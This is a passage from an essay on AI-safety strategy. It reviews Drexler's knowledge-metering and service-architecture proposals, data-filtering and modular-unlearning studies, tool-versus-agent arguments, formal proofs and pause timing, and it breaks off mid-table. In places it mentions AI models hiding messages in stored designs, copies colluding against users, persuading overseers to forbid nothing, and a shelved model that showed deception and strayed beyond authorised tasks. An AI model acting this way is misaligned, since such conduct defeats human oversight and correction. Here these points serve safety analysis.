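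Drexler's method would avoid this exact case, because he wanted compactness within resource limits and simulating a universe takes far too much computation. But Christiano's argument undermines the intuition that a very short program can't contain an agent. A program that searches for ways to achieve an objective can also be short, and it may be one of the shortest programs capable of general learning. Nobody knows whether the most compact general learner would be an agent, and if it is, distillation could increase the risk.

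### Broad knowledge and narrow tasks

AI development took nearly the opposite route to distillation. Developers first train large language models to predict enormous amounts of text on every subject, a stage called pretraining, and the models gain general ability along with the knowledge. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly brings these out in a usable form. The learning algorithm itself is still compact and contains no knowledge, as Drexler said in 2015, but it needs a vast amount of text before it can do anything useful. The system that learns a new task quickly is therefore the trained model, with all its knowledge. No developer has shown a system that starts with almost no knowledge and can become a specialist from a few textbooks.

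Drexler changed his emphasis fairly early, arguing in Section 21 of his 2019 report that AI behaviour can be kept within tight bounds without tightly limiting what the AI knows. His example was again machine translation. Google had trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a later version handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than the version for a single pair. It represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. Such a system gains knowledge of indefinite scope while its task stays well bounded.

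Drexler now expected developers to divide up expertise where this made training more efficient, not to restrict what any part could do. He also thought broad knowledge could help with safety, because a system that has read news, fiction and law could learn to predict which actions people would approve of. He still thought that limits on knowledge could help where the task permits them, and he wrote that broad knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that maximised profit without constraint.

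The 2019 view is more realistic, but it depends heavily on the task staying narrow. A translation model has a narrow task because its training rewards nothing else. A general language model takes whatever task the user types in, and developers increasingly let it act on computers. It therefore has neither the limits on knowledge that Drexler proposed in 2015 nor the narrow task he relied on in 2019.

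### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Researchers have tested a modest form of knowledge metering, mostly to stop people from misusing models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

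The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the missing subject when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. (With the options side by side, models can often pick the right one by its form. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46%.) Scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant scientific texts, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training.

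The researchers then gave the filtered models an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. This exposes a weakness in filtering as a defence against bioweapons, but it is encouraging for Drexler's idea, because the models could still use facts that had been filtered out of their training. Developers must therefore limit what a system reads while it works as well as what it reads in training, which is hard for an agent with internet access.

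O'Brien and colleagues note that when other groups filtered toxic language out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities, which are general tendencies in behaviour. A goal is more like a propensity than a fact, so if they are right, filtering, like compression, removes facts well but goals badly.

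Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below an unfiltered model in biology, and about the same as one in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

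The filtered models could also still recognise medical text as medical. When the researchers trained them to refuse medical questions, the models with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and did not start refusing other questions. So a model can learn to avoid a subject without first learning it.

### Putting knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one version of a model, which lacks the sensitive knowledge no matter who uses it. Several groups have tried to collect that knowledge in a part that developers can detach.

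Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Biology articles changed only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. General learning was about 6% slower than normal. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strictly filtered model. Undoing a standard method for making a finished model forget took 13 million.

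The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The main part of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about a million tokens. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. This matters for metering because any real audit of a curriculum will miss some material.

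In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. A single training run produced a general core with detachable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model was about as bad at the subject as one that had never seen the data, and about as hard to retrain on it. Filtering would have required a separate training run for each of the five versions they compared. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would blur the separation.

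These methods require developers to start training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with three finished open models, which is closer to Drexler's starting point of an AI already full of unmetered knowledge. These models contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to every layer and trained them on hazardous material, while training the old experts to do general work without them. Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5 reduced its score on a test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%, and putting them back restored the score. Removing them also lowered the score on a general test by less than three points, leaving it about five points below the original model's.

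On another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, because much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the network. A further cleanup step, which scrambles the network's internal response to hazardous text, lowered the score to 29.6%, but ordinary further training on data without the life sciences then raised it to 55.0%. Competing methods did worse and mostly ended close to the original model. Still, removing knowledge from a finished model is evidently much harder than keeping it out from the start. That counts against making a learner by removing parts of an existing AI, and somewhat in favour of Drexler's idea of rebuilding it from fresh parts, provided that something trustworthy can do the rebuilding.

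### Models that store few facts

All of these experiments remove a little knowledge, whereas Drexler wanted to remove nearly everything. O'Brien and colleagues dropped about 8% of their documents, and Roland and colleagues' data on special subjects was 1% the size of their general data. The nearest attempts at removing much more come from researchers who mainly want models to be cheap and accurate.

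Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to look up facts in an external database. The database held 54.6 million facts, such as Napoleon's place of birth, extracted from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. During training the models saw the looked-up answers but were not scored on predicting them, so there was little pressure to memorise them. The weights kept general knowledge, such as that people have mothers and are born somewhere.

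A look-up model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on a measure of how many facts were correct in the short biographies it wrote. The same model with ordinary training scored 14.0, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0. The look-up models did as well as their ordinary counterparts on tests of language understanding. Developers can make a look-up model forget a fact by deleting an entry in the database. Such a model is rather like Drexler's infant, which has firm expectations about kinds of facts and few about particular ones. But these models are small, and they had to read all of that text to acquire their modest abilities.

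*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that did well on mathematics problems after learning from 40 billion unique tokens, where large models often use trillions. Its developers think the model's reasoning is partly separate from its coverage of facts, and suggest that future systems could connect a small reasoning core to a separate store of facts. That would be a step toward a distilled learner. But 40 billion tokens is more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and solving familiar types of mathematics problems is very different from learning a new science from a textbook.

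Even a clean separation would help with some jobs much more than with others. A system that designs aircraft parts doesn't need to know about politics, psychology or computer security. But a system that does alignment research has to know how AI systems work, how developers test and monitor them, and how those checks fail, and the same knowledge would help it get past the checks. Limiting knowledge is therefore least promising for help with alignment research, which Drexler considered perhaps the most important benefit, unless people can break that research into pieces, such as purely mathematical problems, that a system could solve without knowing what they are for.

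## Specialised systems and what they can do together

A system limited to one subject can rarely finish a practical job alone. It cannot find out from customers what they want, and it may be unable to explain its answer to them. Drexler therefore proposed connecting many narrow systems into one useful system. He was still developing this idea ten years later, long after he had stopped proposing that each part's knowledge be kept to a minimum.

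### How the parts fit together

In Drexler's scheme, each copy of the nearly empty learner gets a focused curriculum of lessons and practice tasks in one subject. One copy might study theorem proving and another computer architecture. Drexler thought keeping language, politics and geophysics out of a specialist's education might take some care but would not always be difficult.

Each specialist then communicates through a fixed interface, accepting problems and returning results only in the notation of its field. Drexler compared this to an API, the set of standard requests through which one program uses another. A specialist in structures might accept only shapes, materials and loads, and return only stresses, so it couldn't receive a newspaper article or send an email. Developers could also optimise each specialist to do its job with few resources, which leaves less room for other functions.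 Drexler admitted that it would sometimes be hard to judge how much such measures restrict a system.

Drexler had good precedents for getting broad abilities out of narrow parts, including engineering teams, market economies and large computer programs. All of these also need something to divide up the work and put the results together. He treated dividing a task into smaller tasks and translating the results for human users as separate specialties.

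### From a farmer's request to a finished pump

The appendix to the 2015 report describes a system of this kind for engineering design. To see how it would work, suppose a farmer asks for a quiet pump that lifts two litres of water per second to a tank 30 metres up a hill, using a 400-watt solar panel. (The farmer is invented, but the parts of the system are Drexler's.)

The farmer uses a chat and sketch interface that can interpret ordinary language and drawings, but only about pumps. It prompts the farmer for a maximum noise level, and they settle on 50 decibels at one metre. The interface then produces an annotated diagram and a table of requirements.

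A specification generator turns these into a formal description of a physical problem, with a flow, a height, a power limit and a noise limit, but no mention of the farmer or the farm. It also detects that the request is impossible, because the power needed exceeds the limit even for a perfect pump. That power is the flow times the density times gravity times the height, or 0.002 × 1,000 × 9.81 × 30 = 589 watts. An explanation generator translates the problem back into ordinary language for the chat interface, and the farmer agrees to put the tank only 10 metres up. Lifting the water that far takes 196 watts before losses, so a pump with an overall efficiency of 49% will do.

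Design generators then propose impellers, motors and housings, and design evaluators score each proposal against the specification. The evaluators use a simulation server to calculate how water would flow through a design and how much the design would vibrate. If a design reaches 60% efficiency but is too loud, for example, the generators try variations on it. When a design passes, the explanation generator and the chat interface present it to the farmer, who may ask for changes and start another round.

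| Part | What it knows | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and sketch interface | The user's language and preferences, and how people talk about pumps | Diagrams and tables of requirements |
| Specification and explanation generators | How requirements correspond to physical quantities | Formal specifications one way, explanations the other |
| Design generators | Shapes, materials and ways to combine them | Candidate designs |
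| Design evaluators | How to score a design against a specification | Scores, and good designs for the catalogue |
| Simulation server | The physics of fluids, heat and solids | Predicted behaviour |
| Curator | How to recognise and index a design that is both new and good | Entries in the catalogue |

The component with the most knowledge about people does no engineering, and the engineering components have no contact with the user. In a real system, each row would represent a network of smaller specialists, because large engineering projects divide into subsystems and then into specialties such as optics and electronics. Drexler expected designers to copy this organisation from existing engineering firms.

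The system learns by adding to its catalogue. If the finished pump is new and good enough, the curator stores it in a compact standard form with adjustable dimensions, so that one entry covers a whole family of pumps. When another farmer later wants three litres per second, the generators can start from that entry. The system has become better at designing pumps, although none of the specialists has changed. Programmers call this memoization, which means storing a result to avoid working it out again. Drexler also described the catalogue as a growing set of provisional if-then rules, for instance that if the flow and height fall within a certain range, this impeller is worth trying.

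Learning of this kind is much easier to supervise than learning inside a neural network, because engineers can read the catalogue, delete an entry or restore an earlier version. But the catalogue is also the only place where information passes from task to task, so it needs the closest monitoring. A design with needless detail could in principle carry a message from one copy of a generator to a later one. The compact standard form also reduces this risk by leaving little room for such detail.

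### Safe parts can make a risky whole

Drexler saw good reason to think such a system could design things at a superintelligent level without much risk from strong agency. He did not think the layout guaranteed this, because harmless specialists can have dangerous abilities when combined. He conceded that even a system that followed his template exactly might carry unacceptable risks, because methods for finding means to an end form a continuum that "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning".

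The pump system shows why. Its main loop proposes candidates, simulates and scores them, and keeps the best, and none of those steps is specific to pumps. If someone changed the specification to winning an election, and replaced the water simulator with a voter simulator and the impeller catalogue with a catalogue of campaign messages, the same loop would plan a political campaign. Each part would still only answer requests in a fixed format.

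The pump designer is therefore safe mostly because of which specifications it accepts and what its simulator can represent. For example, its specification format has no field for voters. This is a real safeguard, but it lasts only until someone adds that field, and somebody might pay well to have it added.

Software falls awkwardly in the middle of the continuum. Like a pump design, a program has a specification and tests, but once someone runs it, it can act on the world by itself. Software is also one of the things people most want from AI.

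### From engineering to services and agencies

In his 2019 report, Drexler extended the idea from engineering to the whole economy under the name Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything an AI system does for a user, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. "Comprehensive" means that the services eventually cover nearly every task, including developing new services for jobs that existing ones can't do. A society with such services would have access to general intelligence, even if no single system were generally intelligent. Agents would be one kind of product among many and would not drive progress.

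Drexler concluded from this that self-modifying agents would become easier to build over time, but that people would have less reason to build them because services could do the same work. His report also has a chapter on the risks of a world of services, including that the services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen bad actors and make addictive products.

The next version of the idea is more about authority than expertise. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler describes an "agency architecture", which separates four jobs that a single powerful agent would combine:

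- **Proposing.** AI models compete to develop plans and to criticise one another's plans.
- **Choosing.** Humans pick a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
- **Executing.** Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- **Overseeing.** Other AI systems check costs, milestones and compliance with the law, and report to humans, who can revise the plan.

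Suppose a town wants protection from floods. One model proposes a wall and another proposes restoring wetlands, and a critic points out that the wall would send the water into the next town. The council chooses the wetlands. Agents then commission surveys and order plants, and a monitoring system reports after three months that the project is 20% over budget. If a single agent were in charge, it would choose the plan, carry it out and report on its own success, and the council might never hear about the wetlands.

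Drexler compares the arrangement to existing human organisations, which already do things no individual could. He also admits that well-behaved AI systems would not be enough for safety, since the humans who use them may be incompetent or malicious.

In an essay on what he called "open agencies", Drexler made an important change to this idea. He wrote that the architecture specifies roles but not which systems fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A large general model could fill any or all of the roles. The 2015 system was safe partly because its pump designer had no knowledge of politics. In an agency, every part may have that knowledge, and safety depends on what each part has permission to do. An agency is much easier to build with today's models, but the separation between roles may be weak if four copies of one model do all four jobs, because the copies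 could make the same mistakes or cooperate against their users.

Drexler accepted single agents for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, like driving a car. His divided architecture is for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from auditing.

### Whether tools can replace agents

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued for something similar, which he called "tool AI", using Google Maps as an example. Both a tool and an agent work out which action would be best, but only the agent carries it out. Since programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of very capable AI.

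Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will outcompete tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. If a human's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, waiting for the human sacrifices more of the speed it could offer. Human checking can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Most people also want results more than advice, and would rather be taken to their destination than given directions.

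This argument is strong for fast, repetitive decisions. It is weaker for the plans in an agency architecture, because a council that takes two weeks to approve a five-year project adds less than 1% to the project's length.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem, and which experiment to run next. As a quick proof, he says that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting. But this proof only concerns ability, and people want tools in order to reduce risk.

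Many of his examples also involve choices made entirely within the computer. He counts attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input, as a kind of action. Attention greatly improved machine translation, but it did not bring translation systems any closer to having plans for the world. The examples that involve outside resources are better evidence. A chemist who can choose the next experiment will usually learn faster than one who has only a fixed set of results, and the same is presumably true of AI systems doing alignment research.

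*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about plans. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act. This depends heavily on whether the request limits the resources the plan can use. A request to make a company as profitable as possible sets no such limit, whereas a pump specification lists materials that don't include the designer.

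#### General models overtook the specialists

Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) criticises the 2019 report's picture of specialisation more than its picture of agency. It points out that developers can now train one large general model, a foundation model, and adapt it cheaply. This makes it extremely wasteful to train a separate model from scratch for every task, as readers of the report could easily imagine developers doing.

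He illustrates this with invented costs. Suppose automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks then costs $100 trillion, and companies will do it slowly, starting with the most profitable. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 together cost only about $1.1 trillion. In this case, automation would arrive late and then spread very quickly.

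Few companies can afford the first step, so Barnett expects a small number of firms to supply nearly all the important models. A fault in one model could then appear in products throughout the economy, though a few firms would be easier to regulate than thousands. He still sees a reason to specialise, because large general models cost more to run. A translation service doesn't need all the abilities of an AI chief executive, so its owners will want to compress the model it uses.

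#### Drexler's replies

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler conceded that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology had turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would have to be more complex than a set of services, and he now thought language models had undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them.

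He still thought his picture fitted reality quite well at an abstract level. He wrote that "generality facilitates specialization", because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, which makes them cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. He also knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable agency. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of two years of essays, likewise argues that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

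This reply seems right about what is possible, but it is a weaker answer to Gwern, who is mainly predicting what people will choose. An agency takes effort to set up and requires people to keep making decisions, and some buyers will pay to avoid that. For example, someone who wants an AI to earn money on its own has little use for a group of models that gives them options to choose from.

#### The products of 2026

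Buyers have mostly chosen agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing them. "Exploring" may mean only discussing them, but the trend towards agents is clear. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, the leading developers are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. The page adds that developers could not simply decide to produce docile tools, since training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven.

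Anthropic's internal agents preserve only part of Drexler's separation of roles. Having people spend ten seconds approving each of the billion decisions these agents made in August 2026 would have required about 17,000 full-time employees. Claude therefore plans and carries out much of the work itself and makes many of the smaller choices, much as Gwern would expect. Oversight is still separate because the company's monitor is software, so checking Claude's actions takes very little time.

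Drexler was therefore wrong to expect specialists, though he has been partly right about roles. Using the 2015 engineering system as a transitional measure would now mean replacing general agents, which are usually cheaper, more convenient and already in use.

### What a superintelligent theorem prover would be good for

One of the open questions in Drexler's 2015 report was how people might exploit a superintelligent theorem prover. Such a system is the best case for his approach because it needs no knowledge of people or places, its interface can consist entirely of mathematical statements and proofs, and nobody has to trust it.

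That last advantage comes from proof checkers. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a user writes a statement in exact symbols, and the prover supplies a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule. A small program then checks each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. An accepted proof is just as reliable if the prover is careless or malicious. Because the proof could contain something other than mathematics, a cautious user can discard it unread and keep only the fact that the checker accepted it.

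#### The results of autumn 2026

AI systems now prove theorems at a level that most mathematicians did not expect so soon. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. There are 2^*n* settings to try. Under the hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm needs only 2^o(*n*) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n* itself. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, multiplying the number of variables by 100 would multiply the exponent by only 10.

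The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture was that any space which matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. The main result again has a proof in Lean.

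Drexler had listed theorem provers among his examples of narrow specialists, but these results did not require a system that knows only mathematics. Claude is a general model that also writes code and answers letters. OpenAI's models were unreleased, so outsiders have a harder time telling how far the company had specialised them. The narrow part is the checker, Lean. This resembles the pump system, with a general model in place of the design generators and Lean in place of the evaluators. It suggests that developers can sometimes get the safety benefits of a specialist by specialising only the part that judges the work.

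#### The specification gap

Proofs could help with alignment in fairly direct ways. In *Rethinking Our Options*, Drexler expects AI to produce provably secure software on a large scale. Developers could use this software to run untrusted AI systems in an enclosure, with a proof that no program inside can reach the network. Researchers studying the mathematics of learning or of strategic behaviour could also give their conjectures to a prover.

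But a checker only confirms that the proof establishes the statement. Somebody still has to write a statement that captures what people want, and even simple cases can go wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

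A faulty specification for sorting is easy to repair because everyone knows what a sorted list is. Similarly, mathematicians could state the Poincaré conjecture in Lean because "sphere" and "smooth" have standard definitions, but "safe" has no standard definition. A developer might try to prove that an AI never takes an action its overseers have forbidden, but an AI could satisfy that condition by persuading its overseers to forbid nothing. The developer could add a clause that rules out persuasion, but would then have to define persuasion in a way that still allows the AI to explain things.

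A proof also applies only to what its statement describes. A proof that the enclosure has no software route to the network does not cover hardware faults or an employee who reads the screen and follows the AI's advice. A superintelligent prover would make proofs much easier to produce but leave these problems about as hard as before. Developers could also ask a general model to write the specifications, but they would then have to trust its account of what people want, which no proof checker can confirm.

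### Irving's plan for theory-led alignment research

The most ambitious current attempt to use mathematical AI for alignment is Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, covered its launch in June, when it was called Sequent. Irving's group and researchers from Timaeus, a company that works on alignment theory, founded it because they doubted that experiments at AI companies would justify confidence before superintelligence exists. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs.

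The plan relies on AI systems to do much of the research and on theory to check their work. In large numbers, these systems can produce a lot of plausible but worthless research, so people need ways to filter it. Resolution claims, rather boldly, that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that an argument that falls short of a proof can still replace hundreds of them. Its researchers want to alternate between proofs and experiments, so that a mistaken idea has to pass two different kinds of test. Humans with good judgement would choose the research directions.

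One goal is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to prove them for neural networks. It will make assumptions about how training behaves, prove what follows, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

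"Large enough" can mean very different amounts of data. Suppose a theorem shows that the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most *C*/√*n* after *n* training examples, where *C* is a constant. To guarantee a chance of at most 1%, developers need 10,000 × *C*² examples, which is 10,000 if *C* is 1 and 10 billion if *C* is 1,000. If the theorem does not give the constant, developers cannot use it to decide when to stop. It can still show that one method works in principle while another fails however much data it gets.

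Resolution acknowledges these limits. Its theories will describe simplified "toy" versions of real systems, so even a formal proof will never justify full confidence. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, which is a mathematical version of the specification gap. Current models, it says, lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. The settling of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem, had helped persuade its founders that the time was right, but in that case the question had already been posed.

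The autumn's results strengthen the part of the plan that depends on proofs, but they help much less with choosing definitions. Progress on definitions will probably depend on how well people and models can work together on questions that neither can yet state exactly. Resolution has also hired people to work on such questions, in a team that studies the foundations of concepts such as agency and trust. The team was announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, whose writer thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it.

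## Buying time for research

Drexler lists more time for research first among the benefits, and some people who work on alignment value it more than any particular line of research. But time can come from several sources, and a good argument for one may not apply to another.

### Three ways to gain time

Drexler wanted to gain time by meeting the demand for AI with safer systems. If factories can get their designs from a network of specialists, they have less reason to pay for a general agent, so less money goes into making agents stronger. Suppose progress towards dangerous agents is proportional to the money spent on them, and they are two years away at current spending. If safer products take half of that money, dangerous agents will be four years away. This approach is attractive because nobody has to agree to stop anything. But a company can spend its profits from safe tools on building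 agents, in which case the tools may gain no time.

In 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a stricter version, in which developers would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build tools instead. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering development as well as slowing it, but guesses that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes. Customers have so far kept choosing agents, which supports Carlsmith's guess.

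A single developer can also slow down without anyone else's permission. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two ways to do this as forms of "capability restraint". He uses the term for slowing or steering AI development when safety requires it. A developer in front can "burn a lead", which means spending its head start on safety work without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, while continuing to publish safety research that others can use. But burning a lead gains no more time than the length of the lead, and if a developer drops out, the danger from the others remains.

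In a small example from September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned.

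This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept losses for the sake of caution when its own tests go badly, but weaker evidence that such caution gains time for alignment research. A company that shelves a release can still train the next model and use its best models internally, and recursive improvement depends on internal use.

The remaining option is for many developers or countries to slow down together, through regulation, a treaty or pressure on those who refuse. This can gain the most time but is the hardest to arrange.

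### What the argument needs

The argument for buying time has four premises:

1. Safety work needs more time than it would otherwise get.
2. The measure delays the danger by more than it delays the safety work.
3. People use the extra time for safety work.
4. The costs of the delay do not outweigh the reduction in risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended the first premise in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Faults may stay hidden until a treacherous turn, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each one. Developers will probably also change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and start over after some of those changes. Safety measures may also lengthen training. Kokotajlo expects the work to take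 more than a year and is not sure that a decade would be enough.

The second premise is easy to overlook, but if a two-year halt also stops alignment research, the researchers end it where they began. The third premise can fail if, for instance, companies spend a pause improving their products and stockpiling chips. But there is plenty of room to increase the number of people working on safety. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd estimates that thousands of people work full time on reducing the main risks, while more than 100,000 work on accelerating AI. If only 5% of the second group moved to the first during a pause, the first might roughly double.

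The date of a pause matters as well as its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI safe takes 150 units of work. People alone do 10 units a year, but from year 4, AI systems can help and the rate rises to 30. Without a pause, dangerous systems arrive at year 6. A pause after year 4 delays only the dangerous systems, while an earlier one also delays the helpful ones.

| Plan | Safety work done before the danger arrives |
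|---|---|
| No pause | 4 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 100 |
| Two-year pause before AI can help | 6 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 120 |
| Two-year pause after AI can help | 4 × 10 + 4 × 30 = 160 |

Only the late pause is long enough to finish the work. An early pause would have to last five years to supply the missing 50 units, while a late one could end after 20 months. The late pause would still be long enough if the rate of safety work fell from 30 to 25 units a year during the pause, for example because researchers ran out of things to learn from the same models.

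### The sweet spot, and whether to wait for it

The period between year 4 and year 6 is Carlsmith's sweet spot, where AI can transform safety work but cannot yet take over. He suggests that people who can restrain AI development only to a limited extent might do so in this period. Pausing earlier would give them less help from AI, and pausing later would leave them working with systems already able to disempower them. People can also widen the sweet spot by improving their precautions, perhaps with AI assistance.

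Todd similarly argues for a single extra year when AI becomes able to drive its own improvement. This delay would have small downsides compared with an indefinite pause and might reduce the risk considerably. Todd would prefer to spread the whole transition over ten years, instead of the 3 to 12 months it might otherwise take.

Carlsmith has several doubts about saving restraint for this moment. AI systems might become able to take over before they are much use for safety, leaving no sweet spot. The sweet spot might also end too soon. If AI help doubles the pace of capability research from year 4, roughly the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, the two years in the example shrink to one and the work done without a pause falls from 100 units to 70. People might also fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it.

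Treating restraint as a budget may be a mistake. It could work more like a skill, in that an early effort gives governments practice in coordinating, sets up inspections and makes stricter policies seem possible. Waiting would then leave people less able to stop when it matters. Staying in the sweet spot is also risky, because the systems there may be capable enough to produce dangerous successors quickly if anyone tells them to. Carlsmith concludes that there is no decisive argument for concentrating restraint there.

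The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, wants to stop much earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a late pause can come after one already has. Once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which requires much more intrusive supervision than a limit on training. Each year of waiting also increases the number of chips inspectors would have to find.

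The timing example leaves this out, because it assumes that everyone knows the danger comes at year 6. If it might come at year 5, a pause planned for year 5½ might come too late to help. Todd's practical advice, which suits both sides fairly well, is to work out now how a slowdown would operate and how to verify it, so that one can start quickly when there is political support. These preparations do not use up any budget of restraint, and they reduce the risk of braking too late.

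### Why a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. Carlsmith, drawing on work by the researcher Katja Grace, thinks this comparison may make the situation look harder than it is.

In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it leads the new global order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to perhaps 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between those two.

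We can value an order led by your country at 100, a shared one at 75, one led by the rival at 50, and extinction at 0. These values are invented, but the percentages are Carlsmith's. If both countries rush, we assume that each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
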